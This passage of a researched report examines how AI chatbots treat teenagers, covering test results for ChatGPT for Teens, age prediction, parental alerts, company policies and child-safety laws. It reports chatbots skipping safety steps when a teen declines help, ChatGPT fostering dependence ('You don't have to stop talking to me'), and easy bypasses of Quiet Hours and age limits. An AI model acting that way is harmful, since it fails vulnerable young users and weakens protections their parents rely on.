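| Keeping a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Refusing help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction worked best against behaviour it named, such as romantic roleplay. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which a chatbot must detect before any rule about them can help. The fall in emotional dependence is less complete than it looks, because many replies moved only from failing the criterion to partly meeting it.

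The instruction also made chatbots' performance depend less on whether a teenager accepted help. Without it, they failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the simulated teenager declined outside support than when he accepted it. With it, the gap was 1.6 points. Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that some chatbots record before they reply. When that reasoning mentioned a risk but the chatbot skipped a step the criteria required, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused. One chatbot decided not to suggest any help because the user did not want to tell anyone. When a teenager refuses help, a chatbot should ask whom he would rather tell and keep checking whether he is safe.

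These rates do not show how often a real teenager would get a bad reply. The researchers chose difficult situations, ran several versions of each, and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version. The judging model agreed only moderately with the clinicians on replies where a criterion applied. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the rates because only the instruction changed. Models also differed widely. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without any instruction, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time with it.

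For *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers at Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts, about half before the August launch and half after it. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay throughout. On a 13-year-old's account, it would not name a minimum number of calories or help hide an eating problem from a parent, and it recognised fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as dangerous. But it told a tester whose friends thought she talked to it too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

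Child psychiatrists had already picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and the testers compared the replies from before and after the launch.

| Reply to a prompt that called for a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
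| Contained at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The lost questions matter most because the right advice can depend on the answers. For example, when a teenager writes that a friend has said goodbye and stopped answering, what to do depends on where the friend is. The launch may not have caused the change, though. OpenAI could have altered the underlying model over the same weeks, and the testers could not separate the two effects.

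Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. According to Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, the institute behind the tests takes money from some makers of the products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts but not conclusions.

### Guessing a user's age

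Rules for teenagers protect only users the system identifies as teenagers. OpenAI does not check users' ages when they sign up. It places anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 in the teenage version, and since January 2026 it has used a model to predict the age of everyone else. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the person uses it, the topics they discuss and the age they gave. Adults wrongly classified as minors can verify their age through an outside company.

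Any model that estimates age will misclassify some users. Adults treated as children lose some freedom until they verify their age, while children treated as adults lose every protection that depends on age. In December 2025 OpenAI promised to give users the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of their age, accepting that it would misclassify more adults to avoid misclassifying children.

The testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on puberty, lockers, middle-school homework and lifts from parents. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even when testers gave their age as 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13 but continued as before. New accounts run by adults may lack signals that the model needs, and the result might be different for a real 13-year-old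 with a year of history. But a plain statement of age should be the easiest signal to detect, and a parent who saw ChatGPT mention the child's age could wrongly conclude that the protections were on.

Whether a user sees adverts depends on the same guess. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says the company does not currently show adverts to teenagers, but a teenager on an adult account can still see them.

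### Controls for parents

A parent can link their account to a teenager's and set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT will not open, or Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. The parent can also receive alerts about a few serious dangers. Both must agree to the link, according to *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), and the teenager can end it at any time. This gives an older teenager a real say, but it also means that the controls do nothing for a child whose parents never set them up. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say experience with social media suggests that most families will not set them up, because people do not understand or adopt such controls.

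To find out what sets off an alert, the testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents. On each, they posed as a teenager and spoke openly for between five minutes and an hour about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. No alert arrived. After reading the draft, OpenAI said that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The testers replied that some of theirs had been linked that long. Over weeks of other testing, they received four alerts, one three days after the first serious message. None gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell how recent the danger was.

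One of the invented teenagers, "Amara", 14, lives with an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure in her case too, but an alert to her father could have put her in more danger. ChatGPT sends alerts to the linked parent, so it has no good option for her unless it can reach another adult.

Teenagers can easily get around the time limits by changing the device's time zone to avoid Quiet Hours, or deleting one word from the message box to leave Study Hours. Study Hours is a good idea in principle because it lets teenagers decide in advance, while calm, how they want to work when they are tired, much as Murray and colleagues recommend for other hard choices. It would work better as a commitment if it were harder to leave.

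### The rules of other companies

Companies disagree even about whether children should use their chatbots at all.

| Company | Approach to minors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Admits users from 13, with one set of protections for everyone aged 13 to 17 |
| Anthropic | Requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be 18 |
| Google | Admits under-13s to its chatbot, Gemini, through accounts that parents manage, and has a separate version for teenagers |
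| Meta | Suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 but kept its general assistant open to them |
| Character.AI | Closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025 |

Anthropic has the simplest rule, which is to exclude children, but it also faces the problem of detecting them. *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage* reports that Anthropic, too, plans to look for under-age users. A company that excludes children also has little reason to design for those who get in anyway.

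Google has gone further than other companies in letting children use its AI. In August 2026 it turned on Gemini in Google Classroom, the software many schools use to set work, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media had earlier found that Gemini clearly told children it was a computer and not a friend, but still rated both versions for younger users high risk, according to *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens*.

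*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes six ready-made policies that OpenAI gave in March 2026 to companies that build apps on its technology. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None covers teenagers who rely too much on a chatbot, but an outside group, everyone.ai, wrote a separate policy for that. A filter for overreliance is harder to write than one for forbidden pictures, because the habit forms over months and no single message contains the harm.

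### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots for children can regulate what a chatbot may say, how often it must remind a child that it is a machine, how long the child may use it, whether it may foster dependence, and who may use it. The table gives the version of each measure that lawmakers or regulators passed or first published.

| Measure | What it governs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Content and reminders | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal users and safeguards against sexual material for minors. They must tell known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. |
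| New York, companion law (in force November 2025) | Crisis response and reminders | Companions need a procedure for suicidal users, and must tell users of any age at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a person. |
| US Congress, GUARD Act (introduced October 2025) | Access, content and reminders | The bill would bar under-18s from AI companions and require age checks for all users. |
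| China, draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Time, dependence and access | Providers would have to prompt a pause after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship, and not design systems to replace social contact. |
| European Union, AI Act (passed 2024) | Manipulation and disclosure | The act bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. |
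| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act (passed 2023) | Content | Services must protect children from harmful material. As passed, the act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content, but not every private chatbot. |
| Australia, online safety codes (in force March 2026) | Content and access | Companion chatbots must check ages before giving access to sexual or self-harm material. |

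The American state laws rely heavily on reminders, which are weak protection against most of the harms researchers have described. The boy who chats about his quarrel for an hour every night would never see a three-hourly reminder, and a teenager attached to a companion usually already knows that it is a machine. ChatGPT's break reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, and the testers saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. A law that counts only time in a continuing conversation could miss such sessions too.

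Under California's law, companies have duties towards a minor only if they know the user is a minor. This protects them from blame for every child who lies about their age, but it also gives them a reason not to check ages closely. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back, but lawmakers dropped this restriction. China's draft deals with dependence more directly, though a regulator would find it hard to prove or disprove that a product was "not designed to replace social contact".

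Companies are also trying to shape these laws. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* recommends that European lawmakers require age checks that protect privacy and policies for under-18s. Both resemble what OpenAI already does, but such a law could still raise standards among companies that do less.

Official advice from the American Psychological Association (APA) and UNICEF asks for more than the laws do, but neither body can force companies to follow it. The APA, the main professional body for US psychologists, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles. In a statement that OpenAI published, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, asked developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users". He also wanted trusted adults to supervise and discuss children's use of AI, so that young people learn to think independently. UNICEF, the United Nations children's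 agency, updated its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. It asks governments and companies to protect children's safety and privacy and to support their development and wellbeing.

### What the rules leave out

Evidence on how children learn suggests also judging these rules by whether they require AI to give less help as a child improves, protect some practice without help, and treat a 9-year-old differently from a 16-year-old.

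None of the laws in the table, and none of OpenAI's four commitments, requires an AI to give less help as a child improves. OpenAI's tutoring feature, Study Mode, offers hints, questions and checks of understanding, but the company's description does not say that pupils should get fewer hints as they get better. A pupil could therefore get as much help with fractions in June as she did in September and still be using Study Mode as OpenAI describes it.

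Unaided practice gets a little more support. ChatGPT for Teens includes quizzes, which can show a pupil what she knows, and it displays a reminder when she seems to be taking a shortcut with homework. But when the testers asked ChatGPT to do an assignment with Study Mode off, it did so in all 80 attempts, although the reminder appeared in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had done the assignment in about 80% of attempts. Inside Study Mode, a pop-up often offered a button marked "Show me the answer". OpenAI says the pop-up gives teenagers agency over how they learn. But they make that choice when they are stuck and tired, and the Turkish pupils who could get answers from a chatbot mostly asked for them.

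Most of the rules set a single age threshold, at 13 or 18. Testers compared ChatGPT accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no meaningful difference in language, topics or complexity. After the launch, replies to the same mental-health prompts rose from about an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade one. That would suit many 16-year-olds, but a frightened 13-year-old might not understand that she was being told to see a doctor. Earlier research by Common Sense Media, which KPUG mentions, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, so the youngest users most need different treatment.

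Children under 13 use these systems even when the terms of service forbid it. In a 2026 survey that Common Sense Media cites, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. Google at least acknowledges these younger users by offering a version for under-13s.

A reply can be safe and still not suit a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) scored chatbots' replies to simulated children separately for safety and for how well they fitted the child's stage of development. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 4.15 for safety but only 2.80 for developmental fit, and a smaller model, Qwen 3-8B, got 3.90 and 2.23. A rule that only forbids certain content would miss this gap. In one test case from *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a 12-year-old with little food at home asks how to take some from a shop. A chatbot that only declines to help with theft would follow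 its content rules but do nothing about the child's hunger.

### Should companies exclude children altogether?

Banning children from chatbots may seem simpler than making chatbots safe for them if detection fails, alerts do not arrive and chatbots still miss signs of suicide risk. The case for a ban is strongest for companions. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, argues in a statement quoted by Axios that companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency", which worries him especially because teenagers' brains are still developing. On this view, companions do harm through the attachment they are designed to create, so no filter can remove the harm. A ban also doesn't depend on teenagers noticing that they are in trouble or on parents having time to set up controls.

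OpenAI argues that teenagers will use AI anyway. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe space "they're going to go to a less safe model experience". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but some students do open another chatbot when a tutor frustrates them. Excluding children would also deprive them of some benefits. Pupils in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics when their teachers used Gemini, and some teenagers first put a painful secret into words when talking to a chatbot. When California's governor vetoed a stricter companion bill in October 2025, he said it could end up banning children from such tools completely.

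Banning minors from chatbots requires a reliable way to tell a 15-year-old from a 19-year-old. A model that guesses age will let many children through, while checking documents would require every adult to prove their identity before talking to a chatbot. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* reports that testers easily got round the age limits on companion apps in 2025.

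A single age cut-off also fits badly with how young people gradually take over decisions. Someone barred by law from using AI until 18 would start with adult freedom and no practice, at the age when Murray and colleagues expect parents to have become consultants. This is a stronger objection to banning all AI until 18 than to banning companions until 13 or 14, because the second ban would still leave teenagers years to learn with some protection.

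Nobody has randomly assigned children to lose access to AI companions, so the effects of a ban are unknown. When adults gave up AI assistants for two weeks, they became less lonely, but they had other people to turn to. The evidence so far supports treating companions and tutors differently. Young children would lose little that anyone has shown to be useful if they were kept away from products that simulate a relationship, but without supervised tutors they could lose benefits that several trials have measured.

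### How many safeguards anyone has tested

Lawmakers who wanted to require safeguards that work would have few to choose from. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI in October 2026. They listed the risks each study reported and the protections it put forward, and recorded whether each protection had only been proposed, had been designed or built, or had been evaluated.

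For most risks, researchers had only proposed protections. They had built few and evaluated even fewer. Their evaluations often measured whether the technology worked rather than whether it kept children from harm. For example, a filter can correctly flag 95% of dangerous messages and still fail to protect a child if the alert reaches a parent three days later.

The review probably misses some good evidence. Saha and colleagues searched only computing conferences and journals, and 71 of the 100 studies came from one conference on how people use computers. Trials in education or medicine would mostly appear elsewhere, and companies may test safeguards without publishing the results. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' scores on its own tests for under-18s, which cover areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence.

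Those tests measure what the model writes. To learn whether a safeguard protects children, a company would have to follow the children. For instance, it could give break reminders or a stricter Study Mode to a random half of willing families, then compare the two groups of children on sleep, friendships and unassisted schoolwork a few months later. OpenAI introduced its teenage version gradually, so it could have compared the teenagers who got it first with those still waiting.
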